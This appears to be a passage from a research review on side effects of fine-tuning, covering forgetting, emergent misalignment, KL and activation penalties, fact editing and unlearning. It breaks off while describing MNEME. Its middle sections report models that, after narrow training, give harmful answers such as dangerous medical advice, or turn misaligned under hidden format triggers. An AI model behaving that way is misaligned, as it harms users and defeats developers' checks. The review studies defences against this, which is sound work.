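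The study with the invented news articles measured the correlation between divergence and forgetting on two models, two sets of documents and two benchmarks. The correlation was about 0.2 to 0.5 for the news articles, but ranged from −0.55 to 0.39 for biomedical documents. Each correlation comes from only six runs, all supervised. With so few runs, a correlation below about 0.8 could plausibly be due to chance, so these results neither confirm nor refute the claim.

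Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, found a clearer exception. They trained a 3-billion-weight Qwen model on science questions by supervised fine-tuning, then continued with reinforcement learning. The final model's outputs differed more from the original's than the supervised model's did, but it had forgotten less. It also kept about 68% of the attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that the original relied on for the task, compared with 52% for the supervised model. The researchers measured divergence on the old tasks, so this isn't a direct test of RL's Razor, but it does show that a model can change how it answers old questions without getting more of them wrong. The study covers one model, and the reinforcement learning may have repaired some of the damage from the earlier supervised fine-tuning.

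On-policy data alone doesn't prevent forgetting either. Wang and colleagues studied self-distillation, which is on-policy because the model learns from its own answers. When they trained a model on math, science, tool use and coding in turn, its math score was 56% after the first stage and 34% at the end. A model trained with GRPO learned less at first but finished above the original model in every category. Wang and colleagues suggest that a teacher model given the solution favors particular wording, so training changes the model more than a correct answer requires. This fits the view that drift matters more than the source of the data.

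How much a model forgets under GRPO seems to depend on the model and the tasks. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) reports little forgetting when robot-control models learned a series of tasks by reinforcement learning, but only under a combination of conditions, including a large pretrained model. Forgetting returned when the researchers removed any one of them. Supervised training can also do well when its examples suit the model. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), a Qwen model trained on a larger Qwen model's answers forgot much less than a Gemma model trained on the same answers, and it beat the reinforcement-learning models on one difficult science benchmark.

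The five-task test by Luo and colleagues is the strongest evidence that reinforcement learning can cause severe forgetting. They argue that earlier studies used old benchmarks that the models had probably seen before, or only a narrow set of tasks. Their remedy returns to penalizing changes to weights. After each task, it adds the weights that moved most to a protected set and penalizes their later movement away from the latest checkpoint. The 4-billion-weight model finished with an average of 67.3%, compared with 55.9% for the best other method. Protecting the same number of randomly chosen weights gave only 56.2%. The reference checkpoint changes after every task, as Huszár recommended, while the protected set retains the weights that were important to earlier tasks.

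## Narrow fine-tuning that changes behavior broadly

Training a model on one narrow kind of bad behavior can make it behave worse in many other contexts, an effect called emergent misalignment. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on programming requests in which every answer contained a security flaw and no warning about it. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) lists praise for Nazis, lies about facts and dangerous medical advice among the results.

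This kind of collateral change is hard to prevent with a penalty on change. The developer wants the model to change a lot on the training task and not at all elsewhere, but the penalty may reduce both kinds of change.

### How often it happens

*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the effect in two Qwen models, with 7 and 32 billion weights. The training data were the insecure code and three sets of subtly bad advice about law, medicine and security. After training on 5,400 examples from one set, the model answered eight open-ended questions in three formats each. Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. Answers below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence counted as misaligned.

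| Training data | Misaligned answers, 7B model | Same, after training on good answers | Misaligned answers, 32B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0% | 1.3% | 4.2% |
| Legal advice | 25.3% | 0.3% | 40.8% |
| Medical advice | 19.8% | 0.0% | 35.4% |
| Security advice | 26.3% | 0.1% | 40.8% |

Before any of this training, the smaller model gave a misaligned answer 0.08% of the time. Each figure comes from a single run, so small differences mean little, but the effect of bad advice is far too large to be noise.

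A single rate can hide a good deal. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of misbehavior separately, using only prompts outside the training domain. They expressed each change as a share of the room left for it to get worse:

Δ = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A rise from 60% to 80% therefore gives 0.5, while a rise from 0% to 20% gives 0.2. On average, fine-tuning on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to the standard eight questions, but it raised discrimination by 0.18 on this scale. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with the same rate of misaligned answers to the standard questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behavior. Average susceptibility ranged from 0.57 for one Mistral model to almost zero for a recent Qwen model, and had no clear relationship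 with model size.

### A second training run as the baseline

Comparing a fine-tuned model with its earlier checkpoint shows everything that training changed, but not which changes came from the flaws in the data. Betley and colleagues therefore trained two control models. One received the same programming requests with secure answers. The other received the same insecure answers, but the users had asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Neither became broadly misaligned on the original tests. The secure-code control rules out programming data as the cause, and the teaching control suggests that insecure code is most likely to cause broad misalignment when nothing in the request explains it.

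Neither the starting-state nor the inaction baseline covers this comparison, since for a stored model both represent no training at all. A control run represents the same training without the suspected fault. The developer can produce it by training a second copy, whereas an agent that has broken a vase can't return to the start and cross the room another way, except in a simulator. (The comparison with agents is an inference.)

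The measured effect of training on insecure code depends on the baseline. In Kaczér and colleagues' smaller model, this training raised the share of incoherent answers from 1.1% to 19.0%. Training on secure code raised it to 10.7%, so more than half of the increase was not due to the security flaws. Someone who compared the insecure-code model only with the checkpoint before fine-tuning would have attributed the whole increase to the flaws.

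Domingues and colleagues use both baselines. They compare each model with its starting checkpoint and, for 12 of the 13 datasets, with a control trained on the same prompts with good answers. On the test prompts, the controls misbehaved hardly more often than their starting checkpoints. This is good evidence that the test prompts, which deliberately target bad behavior, did not by themselves cause the other models' misbehavior.

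A control is informative only if it differs from the main run in nothing but the suspected fault. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes an experiment in which a few good examples seemed to remove misalignment almost immediately. Most of that apparent recovery came from a difference in answer length and disappeared when the researchers matched the lengths.

The control model can also have a hidden fault. Dubiński and colleagues retested the teaching control on the standard questions, with a note about preparing class materials added to each one. GPT-4.1 models trained on the teaching data then gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, while the rate for the secure-code controls stayed near zero. For GPT-4o, the teaching-data rate was only 0.3%. The teaching control had looked harmless because earlier tests didn't include questions that resembled its training data.

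Researchers disagree about what the bad data do to the model. *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* argues that fine-tuning breaks the restraints added by safety training, so the model returns to its earlier behavior, which would make the effect a kind of forgetting. The controls show that further training alone breaks these restraints far less, but training on bad answers could still break them. The dispute matters less for the choice of penalty than it might seem, because keeping a model's outputs close to its old ones should limit both the loss of old restraints and the growth of new malice.

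### Five defenses

Kaczér and colleagues looked for a defense that a company could build into a fine-tuning service. It had to stop broad misalignment while still letting customers teach the model what they wanted. They therefore also counted bad answers *within* the training domain, where a drop means that the defense prevented the model from learning its task. (Nobody wants a model that gives bad legal advice, but it stands in for any behavior that the original model would have avoided.)

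The developer adds a KL penalty, which penalizes the fine-tuned model for departing from the original model's outputs on the training examples. This needs little extra memory, because fine-tuning adds a small set of weights that the developer can switch off to recover the original model.

**Distance between internal activations.** The LDIFS penalty grows with the squared distance between the old and new models' activations at every fifth layer. Activations are the numbers a network computes on the way to its output.

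In **preventive steering**, the researchers first have the model answer questions under an "evil" instruction and a helpful one. The average difference in activations between the two sets of answers gives a direction associated with evil answers. They add this direction to the model's activations during training, so that training puts less pressure on the weights to shift that way, and stop adding it afterwards.

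**Inoculation prompting** works similarly but uses words. During training, the developer includes an instruction saying that the model is an evil, malicious assistant, then removes that instruction afterwards.

**Interleaved safety data.** The developer mixes ordinary good answers into the training data, here 5% extra, or about 270 examples. In the random version, the examples come from a general dataset. In the selected version, the researchers score each example by comparing the loss of the aligned model with the average loss of several deliberately misaligned ones:

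score = (misaligned loss − aligned loss) / aligned loss

A small constant in the denominator keeps very low losses from dominating. If the losses are 1.5 and 1.0, the score is 0.5. A high score means that a misaligned model assigns the answer a low probability, so training on it should pull the model away from misalignment. The researchers also removed refusals, which scored highly but made general answers less coherent.

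The table gives the smaller model's results, averaged over the four datasets.

| Defense | Misaligned answers to general questions | Incoherent answers to general questions | Bad answers in the training domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 18.1% | 35.7% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 1.3% | 19.2% |
| Distance between activations | 18.8% | 17.8% | 36.0% |
| Preventive steering | 0.8% | 4.1% | 22.8% |
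| Inoculation prompting | 11.5% | 14.0% | 34.6% |
| Random safety data | 2.2% | 18.5% | 35.5% |
| Selected safety data | 1.0% | 13.4% | 36.3% |

The activation penalty had almost no effect at any of the five weights tested, from 0.01 to 1, while the KL penalty went from weak to overwhelming over the same range. The activation penalty may therefore have been too small, so the result is poor evidence against measuring deviation inside the network.

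Preventive steering gave the lowest rate of misalignment, but it failed badly in reinforcement learning. Without a defense, a 3-billion-parameter model improved from 66% to 91% on school math problems. With mild steering it stayed at 66%, and with the strength used in the table it fell to 38%. Steering probably does this damage because, in reinforcement learning, the model has to write its own answers while the evil direction is active.

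Inoculation prompting worked better on the larger model, where it reduced misalignment after training on bad legal advice from 40.8% to 4.5%. But it also weakened learning of the task itself, cutting the rate of bad legal answers from 31.3% to 14.9%. The instruction can also become a trigger for misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the same kind of prompt, and the model later gave misaligned answers under harmless instructions, including one to be direct and honest.

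Selected safety data had the best overall results and didn't slow learning on most harmless tasks. The extra examples make training about 5% longer, and the developer has to train several misaligned models and use them to score the candidates. Kaczér and colleagues estimate that scoring 10,000 candidates takes 0.7 hours on one processor, compared with 80 hours for a hundred fine-tuning runs. Adding 5% safety data was less effective on the larger model, where 7.9% of answers were still misaligned after training on bad medical advice. Raising the share to 50% reduced this to 0.4%.

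The good results for mixed data are in serious doubt. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversation. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions. When it was told to format its answer as a Python string, the rate was 25%. They call this conditional misalignment. Kaczér and colleagues didn't systematically look for such triggers, so some of the misalignment that their mixtures seem to remove may still be there. Dubiński and colleagues didn't test a KL penalty, so their results don't show whether it has the same fault.

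### Harmless tasks that the KL penalty blocks

The KL penalty reduced broad misalignment by more than 90%, but it also prevented the smaller Qwen model from learning some harmless tasks. Kaczér and colleagues tested this with arithmetic in which the symbols have new meanings. For example, if "+" and "×" are swapped, 4 + 2 equals 8.

| Task | Before training | Ordinary fine-tuning | With KL penalty |
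|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary arithmetic | 40.8% | 37.0% | 48.2% |
| "+" and "×" swapped | 0% | 30.0% | 0% |
| Two pairs of symbols swapped | 1.0% | 34.3% | 1.0% |
| Four symbols changed in a cycle | 0% | 37.7% | 0% |
| Questions in Faroese | 0% | 41.6% | 44.6% |

The penalty depends on how much the model's outputs have changed, not on whether the change is harmful. Answering 8 to "4 + 2" differs greatly from what the old model would say, just as recommending a dangerous drug would. None of the other defenses stopped the model from learning the swapped symbols.

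The Faroese results complicate this explanation. Faroese has about 70,000 speakers, and the original model got every question wrong, yet the penalty didn't hurt. Evidently, a model's initial inability to do a task isn't enough to cause the problem. It may arise only when the right answer contradicts something the model was nearly certain of.

Even then, the formula alone doesn't predict complete failure. Suppose the old model gives the new answer one time in a million. With the usual form of the penalty and the weight of 0.1 that Kaczér and colleagues used, total loss is lowest when the new model gives that answer about 69% of the time. The score of zero is probably also due to the length of training or the way the penalty was scaled.

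Changing the penalty weight can help, but the right weight depends on the data. With insecure code, a KL penalty weight of 0.03 reduced misaligned general answers from 4.0% to 0.5% and barely affected the task. With legal advice, the same weight still allowed 18.4% misaligned answers. Raising it to 0.1 reduced that to 3.0% but also cut bad legal answers from 22.7% to 9.2%, and no tested weight prevented the broad effect while preserving the narrow one. A developer who fine-tunes on legal advice may therefore have no workable penalty weight, unlike the robot with the vase and the omelette, which had a wide range of them.

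### Why the broad solution is easier to learn

A model that learns to give bad medical advice usually behaves badly elsewhere too, although in principle it could learn only the bad advice. Soligo and colleagues (2026), as summarized by Kaczér and colleagues, explain that general misalignment requires a smaller change to the weights than narrow misalignment and is a more stable solution.

A model with two weights, *g* and *m*, illustrates the first part of this. Both start at 0. The model's tendency to give bad medical advice is 2*g* + *m*, and its tendency to give bad advice on anything else is 2*g*. The model is trained until the medical tendency reaches 1.

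| Solution | *g* | *m* | Bad medical advice | Other bad advice | Squared distance moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Narrow | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Both solutions fit the training data perfectly, but gradient descent (the usual method of training, which changes weights in small steps that lower the loss) reaches the broad one. The shared weight *g* has twice the effect of *m*, so each step moves *g* twice as far. A penalty on distance moved, such as L2-SP, shrinks both weights but keeps their ratio the same, so other bad advice is still 80% as strong as bad medical advice, however strong the penalty is.

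Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, in *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, prove a more general version of this. For each input, they consider the direction in which the weights would have to move to change the output. If the directions for the training examples overlap with those for other inputs, changing the former must change the latter. Roughly, they show that

average squared change elsewhere ≥ *c* · γ² · average squared change on the training examples

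where γ measures the overlap and *c* depends on how smooth and well-behaved the model is. They confirmed in a small attention network that penalizing distance in weights reduced the movement but didn't eliminate the spillover.

This is a strong argument against relying on small updates, but it only partly explains emergent misalignment. The proof covers training with squared error on few examples, where the weights barely move, and the bound weakens as the training set grows. Betley and colleagues' dataset had thousands of examples, and nobody has measured γ for a large language model in this setting.

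Changing the learning-rate schedule doesn't seem to lead to the narrow solution either. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, with learning rates that fell smoothly, restarted, or rose and fell in cycles. They found no run with a clearly better alignment score at a similar or lower training loss. In most of their experiments, misalignment grew as the model fitted the narrow data better.

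### When the penalty ends

Soligo and colleagues could suppress the broad solution with a KL penalty, but misalignment spread again after a little training without the penalty. The two-weight model offers a possible explanation. Suppose a penalty on other bad advice has held *g* at 0 while *m* has risen to 0.9, leaving the medical tendency 0.1 short of its target. The penalty has not made the broad solution any harder to reach, so if the developer now removes it, training closes that gap mostly by raising *g*, and other bad advice rises by 0.08.

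The return of misalignment looks somewhat like the open door that lets the wind break a vase. In both cases, a comparison made at the end of the action shows little damage, and the damage appears later. But the wind can break the vase without further action by the agent, while a stored model stays the same until somebody trains it again. The return of misalignment is therefore better described as a weakness left by the first training run than as a delayed effect. This distinction makes little practical difference to a second team that receives the model without knowing about the penalty.

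The developer can check for such a weakness in advance, much as inaction rollouts do for agents. They would copy the finished model, train the copy briefly without the penalty, and test it. They would also need to give the original model the same brief training. If both become misaligned equally fast, the new data caused the misalignment and the first run did not create the weakness. This proposal is an inference from the two literatures, and none of the studies discussed here reports such a test.

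In some settings, a temporary penalty can limit unwanted changes even after it is removed. In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) studied a different kind of unwanted learning, in which a model picks up a trait such as a favorite animal from another model's apparently unrelated answers. They applied a KL penalty at full strength for the first third of training, then let it fade to zero. On math data, the probability of naming the animal rose by an average of 0.9 percentage points, compared with 3.3 without the penalty, and the model's math scores improved almost as much as without it. Applying the penalty early worked better than applying it late. The penalty could fade safely here but not with the bad medical data, perhaps because a preference for dragons doesn't help a model solve math problems, while a general tendency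 to give bad advice does help it fit the medical data.

### Which inputs to compare

Kaczér and colleagues measured KL divergence on the training examples, which are the inputs on which the developer wants the model to change. Learning without Forgetting has the same weakness. A developer can instead measure the divergence on a retain set, a collection of examples on which the model should behave as before. In the two-weight model, a penalty on medical answers shrinks both *g* and *m*, while a penalty on other answers pushes only *g* toward 0 and leaves *m* free to reach 1.

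In *Selective Generalization* (2025), Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues compared seven methods for keeping a model aligned elsewhere while it learns a narrow task. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on harmful medical advice and gave each method about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. The methods ranged from mixing these examples into the training data to restricting the directions in which the weights could move. A KL penalty on the good examples and direct preference optimization on pairs of good and bad answers gave the two best trade-offs between learning the task and staying aligned elsewhere, while more elaborate methods did worse.

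Mixing the same examples into the training data slightly reduced general alignment. In a discussion of the results, one of the researchers explained that the model learned the particular patterns of the good answers because someone else had written them. The KL penalty uses the answers only as text on which to compare the two models, and it keeps all of the new model's next-word probabilities close to the old model's. Also, some of the "good" answers were good only in comparison with worse ones.

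The content of the retain set seems to matter more than its size, which may explain why Kaczér and colleagues got a different result with roughly the same number of examples. Their random safety data removed most of the misalignment, but it came from a broader dataset. Azarbal and colleagues also got better results from mixing when they used more varied data.

A second experiment by Azarbal and colleagues supports the same point. They trained a small Gemma model to find greatest common divisors. In some examples, the user proposed an answer, always a correct one, and asked the model to confirm it. The model got better at math but also learned to agree with users who were wrong, even about capital cities and medicine. The retain set consisted of corrections of false claims about capitals. The best method here removed the part of each training step that would have affected those corrections,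 though the results varied widely between runs. The KL penalty and a constraint on internal activations were also promising. But only examples about common divisors stopped the model from agreeing with wrong answers to divisor problems.

The retain set works much like the auxiliary set in attainable utility preservation, since each determines which changes the penalty can detect. In the gridworlds, a handful of random goals was enough because the same damage hindered almost all of them. Choosing a retain set for a network is harder. Azarbal and colleagues taught a model to color points according to a rule that depended on a trigger word. They then reversed the colors for words expressing positive emotions, and accuracy for every other category of word fell to zero. Any other word would therefore have revealed the damage, but adding one word from another category, such as foods, to the retain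 set usually repaired little beyond that word. With five words from one category, the repair began to spread. Words for negative emotions were the hardest to protect. Preserving a network's output on one input doesn't guarantee that its outputs on others are preserved, so random auxiliary goals have no obvious counterpart here.

Azarbal and colleagues suggest choosing examples close in meaning to whatever needs protection. Awasthi and colleagues found that numerical distance between artificial inputs did not predict spillover. That distance has little to do with meaning, but their result still suggests that a developer can't identify the inputs at risk just by looking for those that resemble the training data.

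Kaczér and colleagues' scoring method avoids some of this guesswork by choosing examples on which misaligned models behave differently. It protected the model during fine-tuning on insecure code, even though the misaligned models used for scoring had learned only from bad legal, medical and security advice. To apply the method to another kind of collateral change, a developer would first have to produce a model that shows that change.

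## Editing or removing one piece of knowledge

The choice of a retain set is easier to study when the developer wants to change only one fact. Retraining a language model for that purpose is expensive, so researchers have built model editors, methods that change a small share of the weights in order to replace a stored answer. They write a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Acolman Municipality", "is in the country of" and "Mexico". The CounterFact benchmark includes an edit that moves Acolman to Poland, and it checks three things:

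- **The target:** the model should now place Acolman in Poland.
- **Paraphrases:** it should do the same when the question has different wording.
- **Nearby facts:** it should still place Guadalajara in Mexico.

### From ROME to AlphaEdit

Kevin Meng and colleagues published two early editors, ROME in 2022 and MEMIT in 2023. They had found that a model's recall of a fact depends heavily on a few feed-forward layers in the middle of the network. In their account, such a layer works like a lookup table. It receives a key *k*, a list of numbers that represents the subject and relation, and multiplies it by a weight matrix W to produce a value *v*, which represents the object. To edit a fact, ROME finds a value v₁ that leads to the new answer and changes W so that the key k₁ produces it. In its simplest form, the change is

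Δ = (v₁ − Wk₁) k₁ᵀ / (k₁ᵀk₁)

MEMIT edits thousands of facts at once. In *AlphaEdit*, Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) describe MEMIT's objective as an error on the new facts plus an error on a sample of facts to preserve, which is again a task term plus a penalty on deviation. They argue that editors of this type give the new facts too much weight, so damage to other facts accumulates.

AlphaEdit replaces the penalty with a constraint. The keys of the preserved facts form a matrix K₀, and their values form V₀. Before applying a change Δ, AlphaEdit multiplies it by a matrix P that removes any part of the change that would affect those keys. The result is

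(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀ = V₀

Suppose W is (1, 0), the preserved key is (1, 0) and the edited key is (0.6, 0.8). The preserved key's value is 1, and the edit has to raise the edited key's value from 0.6 to 1.6. The simple formula adds (0.6, 0.8) to W, which also raises the preserved value to 1.6. AlphaEdit can change only the second weight, so it adds (0, 1.25), which achieves the edit and leaves the preserved value at 1. If the two keys were identical, no permitted change could make the edit.

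K₀ comes from 100,000 randomly chosen Wikipedia facts. So many facts use almost every direction at least slightly, so AlphaEdit treats the directions they use only slightly as free. Fang and colleagues made 2,000 edits to the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3, in batches of 100.

| CounterFact score | Before editing | MEMIT | AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| New fact | 7.9% | 65.7% | 98.9% |
| Paraphrases | 10.6% | 64.7% | 94.2% |
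| Nearby facts | 89.5% | 51.6% | 67.9% |

AlphaEdit did far better than MEMIT, and the model kept its scores on six general language tasks after 3,000 edits. But the score for nearby facts still fell by more than 21 points. The equation protects only the sampled facts, and a random sample is unlikely to contain Guadalajara's country. With a sample one-tenth the size, the score for nearby facts fell further, to 56.1%, while the score for the new facts barely fell. The content of the sample can matter even more than its size. According to *Moir* (2026), the math and coding scores of a Qwen3 model fell to near zero with a Wikipedia sample but stayed close to normal with a different one.

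The protection also weakens as edits accumulate. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed the main scores at 2,000 edits. At 5,000, all four models they tested preferred the new answer to the old one only about 49% of the time, no better than chance. Two partly or almost fully recovered by 10,000 edits, for unknown reasons. Llama 3's score on a broad knowledge test fell from about 0.6 to 0.1, and its ability to refuse unsafe requests without refusing harmless ones also declined. The method failed on Phi-3 and Gemma-2, which have different internal designs. *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) attributes part of the problem to small leaks through the approximate constraint, which build up over successive edits. *Massive Editing for Large Language Models Based on Dynamic Weight Generation* (2025) suggests that many edits may also leave too few free directions for new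 facts.

### A new chief executive

Editing one fact in a model should also change its answers about some related facts and leave others the same, so tests need to check both. For example, if a company replaces its Swedish chief executive with a Chilean one, the edited model should give a new answer for the chief executive's nationality but the same answer for the company's founding year.

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) call such consequences ripple effects in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*. Their benchmark, RippleEdits, has six tests, which the table applies to Norfold.

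| Test | Question after the edit | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Which company does Luis Vega run? | Norfold |
| Compositionality I | What nationality is Norfold's chief executive? | Chilean, formerly Swedish |
| Compositionality II | Who runs the company that owns the ferry *Tern*? | Vega, formerly Berg |
| Subject aliasing | Who runs NSL? (the company's initials) | Vega, formerly Berg |
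| Preservation | If the edit adds a director, who are the others? | As before |
| Relation specificity | When was Norfold founded? | As before |

The benchmark has 4,000 edits: 2,000 recent additions to the public database Wikidata, 1,000 false facts about randomly chosen subjects and 1,000 false facts about popular ones. Cohen and colleagues wrote rules by hand for 54 relations, and a program used these rules to generate about 19 to 27 questions per edit. They counted only edits that succeeded and questions the model had answered correctly beforehand.

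The editors averaged between 38% and 66%, depending on the model. They scored at least 86.8% on aliases in every setting, but on GPT-2, ROME answered only 27% of the logical generalization questions correctly and about 38% of each type of composition question. It also scored about 38% on relation specificity, so after the edit the model got more than half of the facts like Norfold's founding year wrong, though it had known them before.

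A much simpler method did better. Cohen and colleagues left the weights unchanged and started each prompt with a sentence asking the model to imagine that the new fact was true. This beat ROME by 29 points on a Llama model with 7 billion weights. Evidently, the model could work out many of the consequences when the prompt stated the new fact, so the failures come largely from how editors store the fact.

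### Facts that a model can state but not use

*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) offers an explanation for these failures. After fine-tuning on new facts, three models could repeat them at least 97% of the time. But when the new fact was only the first step in answering a question, such as one about the nationality of Norfold's chief executive, they answered correctly about 30% of the time. The original models answered correctly 51% to 54% of the time on the same chains of facts.

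According to Shi, fine-tuning teaches the model to produce "Luis Vega" at the end of its computation, but the second step needs a representation of Vega in the middle layers. Shi tested this by inserting the representation that the original model forms when it reads the new name at the right place in the fine-tuned model. On one Qwen model, accuracy rose from between 21% and 28% to about 55%, regardless of which earlier method had made the edit. Inserting the representation of an unrelated name at the same place gave at most 20% accuracy across the models. This is good evidence that the second step still works and that the edit stored the fact in the wrong form.

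Shi's own method, LEGIBLE, trains the phrase "Norfold's chief executive" to produce that representation and penalizes changes to the same phrase for three other companies. On the Qwen model, accuracy on the edit's consequences rose to 71%. The model also kept 66% of the facts with the same relation, compared with 42% after ordinary fine-tuning.

*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports results for five editors on RippleEdits. On average, 62.5% of the facts that should have changed did so, but 64.7% of the known facts that should have stayed the same became wrong. AlphaEdit damaged the largest share, 71.2%, although it is designed to preserve existing knowledge. GLAME, which uses a graph of related facts, changed the most facts correctly (68.2%) and damaged the fewest (54.5%).

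These figures come from one older model, GPT-J, but they suggest that knowing which facts are related helps more than protecting a random sample. Huang and colleagues propose planning the new values of related facts together and refusing an edit when the plan looks unworkable. They report improvements of at least 7% in both propagation and preservation.

### When a correct answer counts as drift

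A developer could instead limit damage by penalizing KL divergence from the old model. Suppose the old model assigns probability 0.95 to Norfold's chief executive being Swedish and 0.01 to Chilean, and a successful edit swaps the two. The KL divergence on that question is then about 4.3, so a penalty weight of 0.1 adds 0.43 to the loss. An edit that changed the name but left the nationality as Swedish would avoid this penalty. If the developer compares the models on this question, the penalty therefore favors an inconsistent model.

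The inaction baseline has the same fault when it penalizes an agent because the rescued vase is still whole. Both methods compare the result with a state in which the intended change never happened, so they count everything that properly follows from the change as deviation. This parallel is an inference and holds only in part.

An agent can collect its reward for rescuing the vase and then put the vase back. A model editor usually minimizes the error on the new fact and the penalty at the same time, so it can't earn a reward first and then undo the work. The edit will probably change the fact without changing what follows from it, which is closer to an agent that never rescues the vase properly than to one that offsets the rescue.

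The penalty also can't be the main reason current editors miss consequences. In a sample from RippleEdits, the model gave its old answer in only 20% to 27% of ROME's failures. More often it avoided answering or said something wrong or irrelevant. On a benchmark of multi-step questions, Fang and colleagues found that AlphaEdit scored about 5% on GPT-J and MEMIT about 3%. Both scores are very low, but AlphaEdit's stricter protection evidently didn't make its score worse.

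One reason may be that AlphaEdit protects stored associations rather than answers. The editor can preserve the association for Vega's nationality while changing the one for Norfold's chief executive, and the answer to the question that combines them should then change by itself. Such a constraint would block only consequences that the model stores separately, such as Vega's employer, and only if the preserved sample contains them. A penalty on changed answers would discourage those consequences and the change to the combined answer as well. Where an editor can identify the associations correctly, protecting them seems better than protecting every answer that depends on them.

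The developer also has an advantage over the designer of an agent, because many consequences of a fact follow by logic, whatever the reason for the edit. If Vega runs Norfold and Vega is Chilean, then Norfold's chief executive is Chilean. An agent's designer often has to guess what a task was for before deciding which of its effects to keep. *ChainEdit* (2025) uses logical rules to update related facts along with the target. A developer could also use these rules to leave the related facts out of the penalty, much as Lindner and colleagues would use a causal graph to protect the consequences of an agent's task.

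However, logic determines only some of what should change after an edit. When a football player joins a team abroad, the player's country of residence will probably change, but no rule guarantees it. If an edit changes who runs Norfold, the answer to "Who ran Norfold in 2020?" should stay the same. Cohen and colleagues tested only consequences within two steps of the edit, and say it is unclear how a program could decide which facts an edit should affect. *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules* (2026) adds that writing the rules takes a lot of work and is hard to scale. As with an office agent's permissions, somebody has to list what may change, but here one rule can cover thousands of edits.

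### Facts that the world has changed

Penalizing a model for departing from its old version also preserves answers that have become false for reasons other than the edit, such as the name of a head of government who has since been voted out. Developers can't identify these answers from rules about the edit.

AlphaEdit also protects outdated answers as firmly as correct ones, because the preserved values V₀ are whatever the old weights produce for the sampled keys. Drawing the sample from a current copy of Wikipedia doesn't help, because the text supplies only the keys. The developer would have to check the old model's answers against a current source and remove the wrong ones from the sample.

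Cohen and colleagues included recent facts in RippleEdits to simulate an outdated model. They collected these facts from changes to Wikidata over 250 days from July 2022, and warn that Wikidata may itself be incomplete or out of date. It is more useful for a developer to test whether the new model's answers are correct today than whether they match the old model's, because the second test counts the old model's mistakes as correct.

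### Popular facts suffer most

A negative flip is a question that the old model answered correctly and the new one gets wrong. Counting only negative flips avoids rewarding the new model for keeping old mistakes, as long as the answer key is current. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* uses this measure to find which facts are most at risk. The researchers built a graph of about 430,000 facts and checked the effects of each update up to five links away. A fact is popular if its answer, such as "United States", appears in many other facts.

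Among facts that the models already knew, popular ones flipped more often than obscure ones in all four models, even when the update concerned an obscure fact and even though models find obscure facts harder to learn. Updates to popular facts also tended to do wider damage, but this pattern was clear in only one model. Similar names explained very little of the flipping. About 90% of the pairs of updated and tested subjects had names with little in common, and these pairs accounted for nearly 89% of the flips.

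The table compares the average rate of negative flips on a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model when the researchers apply their KL penalty to popular facts and when they apply it to other facts.

| Facts used in the penalty | Negative flips |
|---|---|
| None | 79.8% |
| Random | 74.7% |
| Obscure | 71.6% |
| Popular | 68.0% |

As few as five popular facts helped. But obscure facts also worked better than random ones, so popularity may not be the whole explanation. A model that loses two thirds of the tested facts is also still badly damaged. The penalty can make the damage worse if it uses random facts. When the researchers made 100 updates from another benchmark to a Gemma model, random facts raised the rate from 9.3% to 35.1%, while popular ones lowered it to 6.2%.

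### Removing weapons knowledge

Unlearning is training that removes knowledge or behavior from a model, for example because it is dangerous or copyrighted. Besides a retain set, the developer usually supplies a forget set, which is text that represents what the model should lose. The training loss has one term that disrupts the model on the forget set and another that penalizes changes on the retain set.

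WMDP, a benchmark published in 2024, tests knowledge that could help someone build biological, chemical or cyber weapons. The same paper introduced an unlearning method called RMU. On dangerous text, RMU pushes the model's internal activations toward a random direction. On the retain set, it applies a deviation penalty that keeps activations close to those of the old checkpoint, which serves as the baseline.

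Removing knowledge of weapons science is difficult because it overlaps with ordinary science. *Reviving Your MNEME* gives the example of a model that gets worse at chemistry after losing knowledge of biology, because it represents the two subjects with some of the same features. The penalty doesn't directly protect chemistry if the retain set contains none. But a retain set with a lot of microbiology may cause the penalty to preserve some of the knowledge that the developer wants to remove.

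Logic helps less in deciding what a model should unlearn than in updating its knowledge when a company gets a new chief executive. A fact about how viruses enter cells is useful for both vaccines and weapons, and no rule of inference determines which it belongs with. The developer has to judge which uses matter more, just as someone has to supply the purpose of an agent's task.

### Looking for damage without a list

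MNEME, the method in *Reviving Your MNEME* for finding side effects without the training data, works in four steps:

1. Both models read the same general text, about 200 million words and pieces of words from a large public collection or from chat logs. The program records their activations at one middle layer.
2. A small extra network, called a crosscoder, learns to describe both sets of activations with a shared list of roughly 100,000 features, only a few of which are active at a time.
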